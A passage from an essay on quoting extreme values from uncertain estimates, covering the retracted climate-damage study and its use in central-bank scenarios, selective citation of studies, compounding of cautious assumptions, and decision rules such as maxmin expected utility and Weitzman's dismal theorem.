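Protecting a model against sudden jumps in the data is a sensible response to discovering one. But the authors made these choices after they knew which answer they had published, and physicists use blind analysis to keep a known answer from influencing such choices. PIK's summary gives only the combined effect of the corrected data and the extra controls, so it would help to know what the original model gives with only the Uzbek data corrected.

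PIK also reports that the revised estimate is less sensitive to Uzbekistan and stays within the main uncertainty range when the country is left out. Staying within that range is a weak test. If PIK means the likely range, which starts at 6 percent, even a fall from 17 to 7 percent would pass.

Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignored many strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied, in a statement that PIK (2025) sent to the same outlet, that correlations decay with distance. They said they had also tried a cut-off of 1,000 kilometres, and grouping by country as Schötz suggested.

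Schötz's figures for the original model help explain why the two sides see different things in the same data.

| Average correlation between regions | Less than 1,000 km apart | More than 1,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Different countries | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Within a country, the correlation between regions does not depend on distance. The average over all pairs of regions still falls with distance, because nearby regions are more often in the same country. A cut-off at 500 kilometres treats regions at opposite ends of China as independent, although the average correlation between Chinese regions is 0.79. Similarly, *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.33 between the growth rates of European Union countries more than 1,534 kilometres apart, but an average of only 0.07 among countries worldwide that are closer together than that.

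Schötz has the better argument, so the range of 6 to 31 percent is probably still too narrow. Even if we accept that range, a rough bell-curve calculation like the earlier one gives a 95% range that includes zero loss.

### The retraction and the wait for new scenarios

The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, after *Nature*, which had published it, decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors and the institute take full responsibility for the original oversight and will submit a new version for peer review.

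The NGFS had already responded to the critiques in August 2025, when it told users of its scenarios that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". This was true of the central estimate, but the lower end of the likely range had dropped by almost half, and nobody had yet peer-reviewed the revision.

On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) asked users to take it into account when applying the 2024 scenarios. It stressed that the scenarios are not forecasts and that the retraction did not affect outputs that don't use the retracted damage function, including its short-term scenarios. It promised a new method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on them.

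As of early December 2026, neither the revised paper nor the new scenarios seem to have been published. The NGFS publications list showed no new long-term scenarios in late October. PIK is itself working on the update, and its project page, *NGFS VI (CW)*, gives an end date of 31 December 2026.

A new damage function won't settle how large the losses will be, because economists still disagree widely. In *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Somaiya and Holden (2026) compare uncertainty about how much the climate will change with uncertainty about how much damage a given change does. They first applied a single damage function, based on an average of the literature, to the full range of plausible temperatures from all the climate scenarios, and found losses of 0 to 7 percent of output.

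Aerts and colleagues had done roughly the reverse in 2024, keeping to one warming scenario and changing the damage function. The loss by the end of the century ranged from 2 to 45 percent. The two exercises don't match exactly, but the difference in results is so large that the mismatch hardly matters. Somaiya and Holden also find that the damage function is the largest source of uncertainty, and write that there is no consensus even on the basic relationship. For example, economists do not agree on whether warming lowers output once or slows growth permanently.

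### Was the estimate wrong?

The published calculation was wrong, as its authors accept. That error doesn't prove that 19 percent is too high, because a faulty calculation can still give a figure close to the correct one.

The best evidence that the estimate is too high comes from other studies. The economists Peter Howard and Al McGartland report a meta-analysis of 38 studies, including the retracted paper, in *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Without that paper, the central estimate is a loss of 7 percent at 3°C of warming. That is a much smaller loss than 19 percent by 2049, and it would come later, because the world would reach about 3°C only around 2100 under current policies.

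Howard and McGartland caution that such estimates are conservative because the common methods leave out some kinds of harm. One method, for instance, ignores deaths and sea-level rise. If most of the 38 studies have similar omissions, their agreement is weaker evidence than you would expect from so many studies.

The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, says its projections, which used different data, agree with those of Kotz and colleagues in sign and order of magnitude. But 6 percent and 19 percent are within the same order of magnitude, so this agreement does little to show which is closer to the truth.

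A reader who raised their estimate most of the way to 19 percent because of this study should now move it most of the way back. The retraction removes a reason to believe the loss is very large, but it isn't evidence that the loss is small.

### Was its size a fair warning?

One of *Nature*'s anonymous reviewers wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results", and called them "unintuitively large", but approved the paper after an exchange with the authors. Hsiang told AFP that the 62 percent figure surprised people because most think 20 percent is already very big. His group then tried to reproduce it.

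The reviewer and Hsiang had much the same suspicion, but only Hsiang's group tested it. The data and code were public, so the network could have run the same test before using the estimate in its scenarios.

The size of the estimate would have been a poor reason to reject it outright. Bearpark and colleagues compared it with similar studies and found it about three times too large to fit with them. Aerts and colleagues compared it with the whole literature, in which one further degree of warming reduces output by 1 to 25 percent, and found it high but not the highest. When estimates vary this much, sound studies could easily differ by a factor of three.

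The estimate agreed with earlier work once Uzbekistan was removed, but that doesn't prove much either. Researchers tend to check surprising results most carefully, so some of the earlier, lower estimates may contain mistakes that nobody has looked for. For a fair comparison, those estimates would need the same checks.

### Can a stress test use an extreme value?

A stress test checks whether banks would survive a given loss, so it can reasonably use 15 percent even if a loss that large will probably never happen.

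But a high estimate guarantees only that a "severe but plausible" scenario is severe. The argument that the damage function was plausible relied on the quality of the study behind it. If the losses are large only because someone used the wrong exchange rate for Uzbekistan, they are not evidence that the world economy could lose that much.

Other evidence might still support a scenario just as severe. Howard and McGartland think damage at least as large as in the retracted study is possible but less likely than their central estimate. They advise banks to draw on the whole pool of projections instead of a single paper. For example, a supervisor could use a value that only 5% of the pooled projections exceed, and check that it doesn't depend on any one study.

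The network also used the estimate for two purposes that require different numbers. Aerts and colleagues recommended it as both a better estimate of the losses and a cautious one. The network then used the study's median as the core estimate in its scenarios, and reported that the results strengthened its earlier finding that a coordinated transition costs less in the long run than doing nothing. That comparison should use the whole range of possible damage, weighted by probability. A deliberately high figure makes inaction look more expensive than the evidence supports, even if that finding is correct.

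The same standard applies to the official storing grain. Suppose leaving out one village lowered the ninth crop study's estimate from 9 to 4 percent, and a clerk had recorded that village's harvest in the wrong units. The study would no longer be a reason to think a 9 percent loss possible. The official might still prepare for one if old tax records showed that an epidemic had once destroyed that much of the harvest.

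## What goes wrong when only one end of a range is quoted?

The central banks explained why they had chosen a high estimate, so critics could dispute their reasons. Readers often see only the chosen figure. From the same nine crop studies, one campaigner could write that the disease destroys "up to 11 percent" of the harvest, and another that it may destroy "as little as nothing". The 11 percent is the upper end of the ninth study's interval. The "nothing" comes from the lowest study, which found a loss of 1.5 percent but whose interval extends below zero if its standard error was 1.

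Neither campaigner has lied. "Up to 11 percent" would still be true if the real loss were 2 percent. But a reader couldn't tell from either sentence that eight of the nine estimates lie between 1.5 and 4.5 percent.

Picking the most extreme study and then quoting the far end of its uncertainty range exaggerates the result twice. Taking the worst value at every step of a calculation can exaggerate it far more.

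### The highest of 20 studies

Suppose 20 teams survey the crop independently and without bias, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and the true loss is 3 percent. The highest of their 20 errors is below some value *x* only if all 20 are. If Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single bell-curve error is below *x* standard errors, then

$$P(\text{highest error}<x)=\Phi(x)^{20}$$

This probability is one half when Φ(*x*) is 0.966, which means *x* is 1.82. The highest study is therefore as likely as not to overshoot the truth by more than 1.8 standard errors. For the average overshoot, we weight each possible error by how often it is the highest:

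$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\cdot 20\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{19}\,dx\approx 1.87$$

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, Φ(*x*)¹⁹ is the chance that the other 19 errors are smaller, and the factor of 20 accounts for the fact that any of the teams could have the highest. The upper edge of that study's 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors higher, so it overshoots by about 3.8 standard errors.

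| Number of studies | Average overshoot of the highest (standard errors) | Average overshoot of its upper edge | Chance that its 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.96 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.12 | 88% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.83 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.47 | 8% |

With 20 crop surveys, the highest estimate of the loss would average 4.9 percent, and the upper end of its range would average 6.8 percent. A campaigner who wanted a low figure could quote the lowest estimate from the same surveys, about 1.1 percent, or say that the loss might be zero. The average of all 20 estimates would usually be within half a percentage point of the true loss.

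More research makes this problem worse because each new study, although it improves the average, gives campaigners another chance to find an extreme. The table assumes flawless studies, but real errors have heavier tails, so real extremes are further out than it shows. Journals' preference for striking results is a separate problem, because someone can pick the highest of 20 studies even when journals have published them all.

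### A list of studies can be just as selective

The blogger Scott Alexander describes this kind of selection in *Beware The Man Of One Study* (2014). He imagines a drug that works slightly. Most studies find a slight benefit, but a few find a large one and a few find harm. The manufacturer takes doctors to lunch and shows them a study from the favourable end, while an alternative-medicine website cites one that found harm. Both studies are by respected scientists and are about as rigorous as the rest.

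A sceptical doctor might ask whether anyone has replicated the result, and the manufacturer could produce two more studies that agree. This is weak reassurance if the three studies are the highest of 20, because the three highest estimates overshoot the truth by about 1.5 standard errors on average. In the crop example, combining them with the inverse-variance rule would typically give a loss of 4.5 percent and a 95% interval from 3.3 to 5.6, which excludes the true loss of 3. Asking for three studies instead of one can therefore make someone more confident in a wrong answer.

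Advocates can also mix up different questions. Alexander's example is Depakote, a drug for bipolar disorder that works better against mania than against depression. A critic can cite a sound study of Depakote for depression as proof that the drug does not work.

Alexander found meta-analyses and surveys of economists on both sides of the question of whether minimum wages reduce employment, as well as opposing open letters from 500 and 600 economists. He advises readers who meet an overwhelming case to search for an equally overwhelming one on the other side. That search can reveal that evidence was selected, but readers need all the estimates together to judge who is right. Alexander admits that he has no good positive advice for the many questions where nobody has collected them.

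### Caution at every step

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cancer risk from a chemical. The agency estimated how much of it reached the environment, how much people were exposed to, and how much cancer each dose caused. At each stage it tended to choose the assumption that gave the higher risk. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. It calculated exposure for a person who spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot, and it used data from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal.

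Each choice may look prudent by itself, but the exaggerations multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk (2⁵).

To see how improbable such a result can be, suppose an official estimates the money lost to the crop disease by multiplying the area planted, the share of it infected, the share of the crop lost in the infected area, the normal yield and the price of grain. For each factor, the official uses the 95th percentile, a value with only a 5 percent chance of being too low. Suppose also that the factors are independent and *lognormal*, meaning the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, and that all five curves have the same standard deviation, σ.

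Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Each factor is 1.645σ above its centre, so the sum is 5 × 1.645σ above its own centre. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √5 × σ. The official's figure is therefore

$$\frac{5\times1.645\,\sigma}{\sqrt5\,\sigma}=\sqrt5\times1.645\approx3.68$$

standard deviations above the centre, and the true loss exceeds it only about once in 8,500 cases. The official may have meant to allow a one-in-20 chance of being too low. If each cautious value is twice that factor's median, the official's figure is 32 times the median loss. A figure with a real one-in-20 chance of being too low would be 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7, times the median.

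With two factors treated this way, the figure is too low once in 100 cases, and with ten, once in about 10 million. These results assume that the factors are independent. If the logarithms of the five factors had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the figure would be too low about once in 60 cases. The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses the most favourable value for every cost.

Real inputs can be uncertain by much more than a factor of two. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two values for each of three factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

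Nichols and Zeckhauser worry most about comparisons. If chemical A is twice as dangerous as B, but the assessments exaggerate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator could ban B even though it is safer.

Something like this nearly happened when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985. Critics warned that the change would increase benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers who had breathed concentrations over 1,000 times higher than the public did. The lead estimate included only harms that researchers had documented near everyday exposures, and for adults it covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The lead limit survived partly because even the exaggerated estimate of the benzene risk was small.

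The lead estimate also shows that official figures can be too low. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputes the general charge that risk experts are overcautious. The multiplication argument doesn't settle that dispute, because cautious inputs can't make up for a kind of harm the calculation leaves out.

### How a range became "11 degrees"

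In 2005 the British project climateprediction.net published results from a climate model that volunteers had run on their home computers. The researchers wanted to know the model's *climate sensitivity*, which is how much the world eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. They varied six settings that affect clouds and rain, using values experts considered plausible, and analysed about 400 versions of the model.

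Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005), in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels*, report sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5°C. Most were close to 3.4°C, the value for the unaltered model, and 4.2 percent were above 8°C. The 4.2 percent figure is not a probability, because the choice of settings was fairly arbitrary, and the researchers said they could not give an objective probability distribution. When they left out every model version in which they had changed one particular setting, none of the rest exceeded 8°C. Their main finding was that comparing the versions with today's climate did not rule out the extreme ones.

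The press release, *Bleak first results from the world's largest climate change experiment* (2005), gave only one warming result, "up to 11°C". The Independent described global warming as "twice as bad as previously thought" in its headline, according to Democracy Now!'s *Global Warming Much Worse Than Previously Thought* (2005). Many reports also treated the figure as a forecast for 2100, although it was an estimate of climate sensitivity, which describes eventual warming.

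Some journalists did better, such as Brahic, who gave the whole range of 2 to 11°C for SciDev.Net and compared it with the earlier range of 2 to 5°C. But Inkstain's *Uncertainty in the GCM's* (2005) reports that a search found no headline saying temperatures "may only rise 2 degrees C", although the data would have supported one equally well.

Myles Allen, the project's principal investigator, blamed the journalists. He said in the BBC article *A load of hot air?* (2006) that scientists can't guard against reporters who embroider a press release without reading the paper. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt disagreed in *How not to write a press release* (2006), arguing that anyone could have predicted the coverage from the release. Schmidt seems right, since even a careful reporter could not have learned from the release that most versions warmed by about 3°C.

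Allen had a better argument for leaving out the central figure. The researchers had started with a model whose sensitivity was about 3°C, so getting that value back told them little, and their discovery was the spread. Schmidt accepts this, but readers still need the central figure to make sense of the spread, even if that figure was already known.

The 11°C figure also distorted coverage of later research. In 2006 a team led by Gabriele Hegerl estimated climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 6.2°C. The top of that range was above the usual upper limit of 4.5°C, but National Geographic News announced that the climate was "less sensitive" than predicted. A reader of Schmidt's post pointed out that the headline made sense only in comparison with the extreme results.

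### A pause that depended on the starting year

Over the next decade, people who doubted global warming promoted an unusually low figure, arguing that warming had paused since 1998. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2013 that the world warmed by 0.05°C per decade from 1998 to 2012, compared with 0.12°C per decade since 1951.

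1998 was exceptionally hot because of El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, so a short trend that starts that year looks flat. The warming trend over the 15 years from 1996 is 0.14°C per decade. The uncertainty range for the trend from 1998 was also wide, from −0.05 to 0.15°C per decade. People who said the trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero were right, but it was also indistinguishable from the long-term rate.

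According to *The pause in global warming*, the idea of a pause gained traction among climate scientists as well as campaigners, despite little evidence of anything more than a fluctuation.

### The highest emissions scenario as a default

Nobody can predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit this century, so researchers run climate models on several scenarios. For years, one of the most prominent was RCP8.5, published in 2011, in which annual emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster say in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that it was at about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without new climate policy. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them communicated badly.

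A study that treats such a scenario as the expected future starts with a high value. If it then uses high estimates of the warming from each tonne of carbon dioxide and the damage from each degree of warming, it compounds these high values as the EPA did.

In 2026 the researchers who design these scenarios replaced the highest one. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. Many of the lowest paths no longer match actual emissions, which have not fallen as those paths required. The new High scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible". The researchers expect it to be less likely than the middle scenarios, but they don't assign probabilities to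 any scenario.

In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The highest old scenario gave 4.7°C of warming by 2100, and the highest new one gave 3.3°C, with a 5–95% range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. The Medium scenario, which keeps climate policies as they were in 2025, gave 2.9°C.

President Trump responded to the change by posting that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG!" He treated a deliberately extreme scenario as the forecast, the same mistake as calling it business as usual. Severe warming also remains possible, as Hausfather calculates that even the Medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150.

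Measuring the progress from clean energy and climate policy against an extreme scenario can also make it look too large. Hausfather and colleagues compare warming by 2100 under current policies with the average of the old no-policy scenarios, and put the progress at about 0.7°C. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline instead would put it at about 1.7°C.

### Leaving out the extremes also misleads

A reader who is tired of exaggeration might ignore the most dramatic figures. Dropping the three highest of 20 sound studies lowers their average by about a quarter of one study's standard error, which is more than the standard error of the average itself. Dropping the three lowest as well would correct the average, but the remaining 14 studies would agree more closely than the full set does.

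Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists lean towards the less alarming end of a range, a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. For example, the IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

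The IPCC's next report, in 2007, projected a total sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. No reliable model could predict how much faster the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might flow into the sea, so the report left out any future acceleration, which had the same effect on the total as estimating it at zero. The report stated the omission in a caveat, but the top of its range was still 0.59 metres. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

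Scientists also have reason to fear false alarms. In February 1992 NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared, so newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues point out that waiting for complete evidence can mean failing to warn people of a real danger.

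Their evidence for a general bias is suggestive but limited. They rely on few comparisons, and acknowledge that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than occurred. They also treat carbon dioxide emissions, which were tracking the highest scenarios, as a case of underestimation. Emissions have since grown more slowly, and scenario designers now call the path that looked realistic in 2013 implausible. The sea-level example is stronger because the missing process could add a great deal to the rise but was unlikely to reduce it.

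### Would the argument work in the other direction?

A simple test is whether we would accept the same reasoning if it favoured the other end. A press officer who thinks "up to 11°C" is a fair summary should be equally willing to publish "as little as 1.9°C" under the title "Encouraging first results". Someone who measures warming from 1998 should also accept measuring it from 1996. An official who dismisses the ninth crop study because it is only one survey should also dismiss a single survey that finds no loss.

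The test allows us to treat one end as more likely than the other. The climateprediction.net results extended 8°C above the central value but only 1.5°C below it, and reporting that difference is not biased. There may also be independent evidence against one end. Schmidt thinks evidence from past climates practically rules out the highest sensitivities. That is a good reason to discount them, provided we would also accept evidence of the same quality against the lowest.

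A fair report gives a central figure and a range, and explains why it mentions any extreme. The 2005 press release could have begun like this:

> Most versions of our model eventually warm by about 3.4°C if carbon dioxide doubles, but the full range is 1.9 to 11.5°C. About 4 percent of versions warm by more than 8°C. That share depends on which settings we tried, so it is not the probability of such warming. We mention these versions because comparing them with today's climate did not rule them out.

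The report should also say what kind of central figure it gives. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a chemical that has a 90 percent chance of causing one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10 percent chance of causing ten. The most likely figure is one, but the probability-weighted average is 1.9. A regulator who hears only "up to ten" can't work out either figure.

A single central estimate can mislead, as 6 percent would for the nine crop surveys. It would be better to report the ninth result separately from the eight earlier ones, and to explain how the ninth survey's methods differed and whether anyone has checked them.

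## When should an unlikely extreme decide what to do?

Suppose an official can buy a reserve of grain for 2 million dollars. If the disease destroys more than 8 percent of the harvest, the reserve will prevent a shortage that would do 100 million dollars' worth of damage. If the loss is smaller, the country can manage without the reserve, and the money is wasted. Let *p* be the probability of a loss above 8 percent. The reserve then prevents 100*p* million dollars of damage on average, so it is worth buying when

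$$100\,p>2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>0.02$$

To apply this condition, the official only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 2 percent, not the best estimate of the loss. The answer depends on which studies might be badly wrong.

| Belief after the ninth study | Best estimate of the loss | Probability of a loss above 8% | Buy the reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every study (inverse-variance rule) | 6.0% | 0.2% | No |
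| Doubt only the ninth study | 3.1% | 0.002% | No |
| Doubt only the earlier studies | 8.9% | 82% | Yes |
| Doubt both | 6.0% | 41% | Yes |

The first and last rows have the same best estimate but lead to opposite decisions. Someone who trusts every study is nearly sure the loss is close to 6 percent, which the country can manage. Someone who doubts both sides thinks it is probably near 3 or 9 percent, and 9 percent would be a disaster.

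The official may not know which row to believe. Suppose they give a 95 percent weight to the view that only the ninth study is doubtful, and 5 percent to the view that both sides are. Then

$$p=0.95\times0.00002+0.05\times0.41\approx0.0206$$

which is just enough to justify buying the reserve. The official's best estimate of the loss is only about 3.2 percent, and there is a 98 percent chance that nobody will need the grain. Nearly all of the expected damage comes from the view with the 5 percent weight.

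### When damage rises faster than its cause

The reserve matters only above a sharp threshold. But an unlikely extreme can also dominate the decision when damage rises smoothly, as long as each extra step does more harm than the last.

In *The importance of ‘extremely unlikely’ events*, Quiggin shows this for carbon dioxide, using a bell curve for climate sensitivity centred on 3.5°C, with a 10 percent chance of a value above 6°C. High values matter more because each tonne of carbon dioxide then causes more warming, each extra degree does more damage, and people who are already poorer suffer more from losing another dollar.

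If the world stabilises carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million, one more tonne does about $40 of harm at the median climate sensitivity. The average over the whole distribution is $116, and the highest tenth of sensitivities account for nearly half of that. These results don't require a heavy-tailed distribution, since Quiggin replaced the highest 5 percent of values with a single, less extreme one.

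The exact share depends on the curve. In 2021 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C, so a similar calculation today would probably give the tail less weight. But a policy based on the median would still leave out much of the expected harm.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The official's calculation has the same form as one that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply to much larger disasters. When a safety report gives a tiny probability of catastrophe, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

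$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

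Giving a scientific paper a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed is not especially harsh. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

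The correction matters most when the stated probability is tiny. If a report gives a probability of 10 percent, a small chance of error in its argument hardly changes that figure. If it gives one in a billion, almost any alternative figure would be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the probability. By the same logic, doubt should lower a probability very close to 100 percent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at a conference on global catastrophes, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify acting on a number that small.

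The weak point is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. In one of their own examples, before the American particle collider RHIC started up, physicists estimated that it had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would make it 0.3 percent likely to be flawed.

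The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

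Independent arguments are the best remedy. The main safety analysis for CERN's Large Hadron Collider argued first that any tiny black holes would evaporate. Second, any stable enough to survive would probably keep an electric charge, so natural ones would stop inside the Earth or other bodies, where we would already see their effects. Third, even stable, uncharged ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The danger would be real only if all three arguments failed.

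### Choosing with weights or without them

One rule is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of how good or bad its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. When several models are plausible, the official can also weight each model by its probability, as in the 95-to-5 calculation. This uses all the official's beliefs, including minority ones, and gives an extreme as much influence as its probability and severity justify. But the official may have no good reason for the weights. Here the decision changes when the weight on the more alarming view falls below about 4.9 percent, and nobody could show that the right figure is 5 percent rather than 4.

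Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe a rule that avoids such weights. The decision-maker lists every probability distribution they consider reasonable, calculates each action's expected utility under each distribution, and judges the action by its lowest result. They then choose the action whose lowest result is highest. In symbols, the value of an action *f* is

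$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\;E_P\,[u(f)]$$

where *C* is the set of distributions and *u* is the utility of each outcome.

The argument for this rule starts from a common preference. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if red has less than an even chance, black must have more. With a prize of $100, the expected payoff is $50 for the first urn but could be as low as zero for the second.

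Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if following the maxmin rule. Under the most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either. For instance, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on guarantees an even chance of winning from the unknown urn.

In the crop example, an official who considers all the rows in the table reasonable would focus on the 82 percent. Going without the reserve then has an expected cost of 82 million dollars, so the official would buy it even if it cost 50 million. The official would do this however implausible the 82 percent seemed, as long as it stayed on the list.

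Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that accepting such preferences as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information. For example, suppose you will win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so your worst expected payoff is $50. A friend then draws a ball from the unknown urn and offers to tell you only whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the chance of heads equals the unknown share of red balls, and if they don't, it equals the unknown share of black balls. Either answer lowers your worst expected payoff from $50 to zero, so you might pay your friend not to tell you.

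In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that these effects are trade-offs that arise naturally when people don't know the probabilities. That may explain the behaviour, but it would be hard to defend a public official who refused a free survey because its result might be confusing.

### Robust plans and precaution

Lempert and colleagues, whose definition of deep uncertainty we used earlier, recommend *robust decision making*. Analysts use computers to test many plans against many possible futures. They look for a plan that performs acceptably in most of them, find the futures in which it fails, and revise it. Such a plan often includes signals for when to change course.

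For the grain reserve, the analysts might compare how much the official would regret each choice. Buying a reserve that proves unnecessary wastes 2 million dollars, while failing to buy one that proves necessary costs 98 million dollars more than buying it would have. People who disagree about the ninth study could still agree to buy the reserve, or at least see that they disagree about whether *p* exceeds 2 percent.

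The method still requires some judgments about probability. Someone has to decide which futures to test and how many failures to accept. A plan's failure in only 50 of 1,000 simulated futures is reassuring only if those 50 are not much more likely than the rest.

The *precautionary principle* is less formal. The version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration says that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is sensible when proof would arrive only after the damage. Under stronger versions, regulators should forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe.

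The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because each one carries risks. For example, spraying every field might poison farm workers, but leaving the fields unsprayed might cause a famine. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others. He was more sympathetic to a narrower principle for catastrophes, which would still take account of the cost of precautions.

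This objection is convincing against a general ban on risky action but weak against the reserve. The official can list what might go wrong with stored grain, such as rats or mould, and none of it comes close to 100 million dollars.

### The dismal theorem

All these calculations put a limit on the damage. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) considers what happens when there is no known limit. He proves that, under certain assumptions, the amount people should sacrifice today to protect the future grows without limit, a result he calls the "dismal theorem".

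The proof considers how much an extra unit of consumption would be worth in the future. Let *C* be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let *y* be its logarithm. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit is worth *C* to the power −η, where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who have half as much, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth as much. Apart from a discount for time, the average value of an extra unit is

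$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\eta y}f(y)\,dy$$

where *f* is the probability density of *y*. As *y* falls, the first factor grows exponentially, so the integral is finite only if the probability of terrible outcomes shrinks even faster.

The tails of a bell curve with a known standard deviation shrink fast enough to keep the integral finite. But if people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, and started out knowing little about it, their posterior is a heavy-tailed Student's *t*. Its tails shrink only as a power of *y*, which is too slow to offset the exponential factor, so the integral is infinite. More data makes the tails thinner, but the integral stays infinite with any finite amount of data.

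The theorem therefore needs three main assumptions. People must remain averse to risk however poor they become. They must be using limited data to learn how widely outcomes vary, with a prior that allows the variation to be very large. And they must know nothing else that limits how bad things could get.

Weitzman avoids concluding that society should spend an infinite amount by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation's collapse. He shows that the answer depends heavily on this floor. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that would end life, η is 2, and people value survival at 1,000 times current consumption. They should then be willing to give up about 83 percent of their consumption to prevent it. If they value survival at only 100 times, the figure is 33 percent. Nobody knows the right value to within a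 factor of ten.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agrees with the mathematics but disputes the assumptions. The first assumption implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid a vanishingly small chance of zero consumption. Under it, society would pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10 to the power of minus one million. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

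The tail must also be very heavy, and how heavy depends on people's aversion to risk. Nordhaus describes the tail with a number *k*, where a smaller *k* means a heavier tail. In his simplified version, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite whenever

$$\eta<k+1$$

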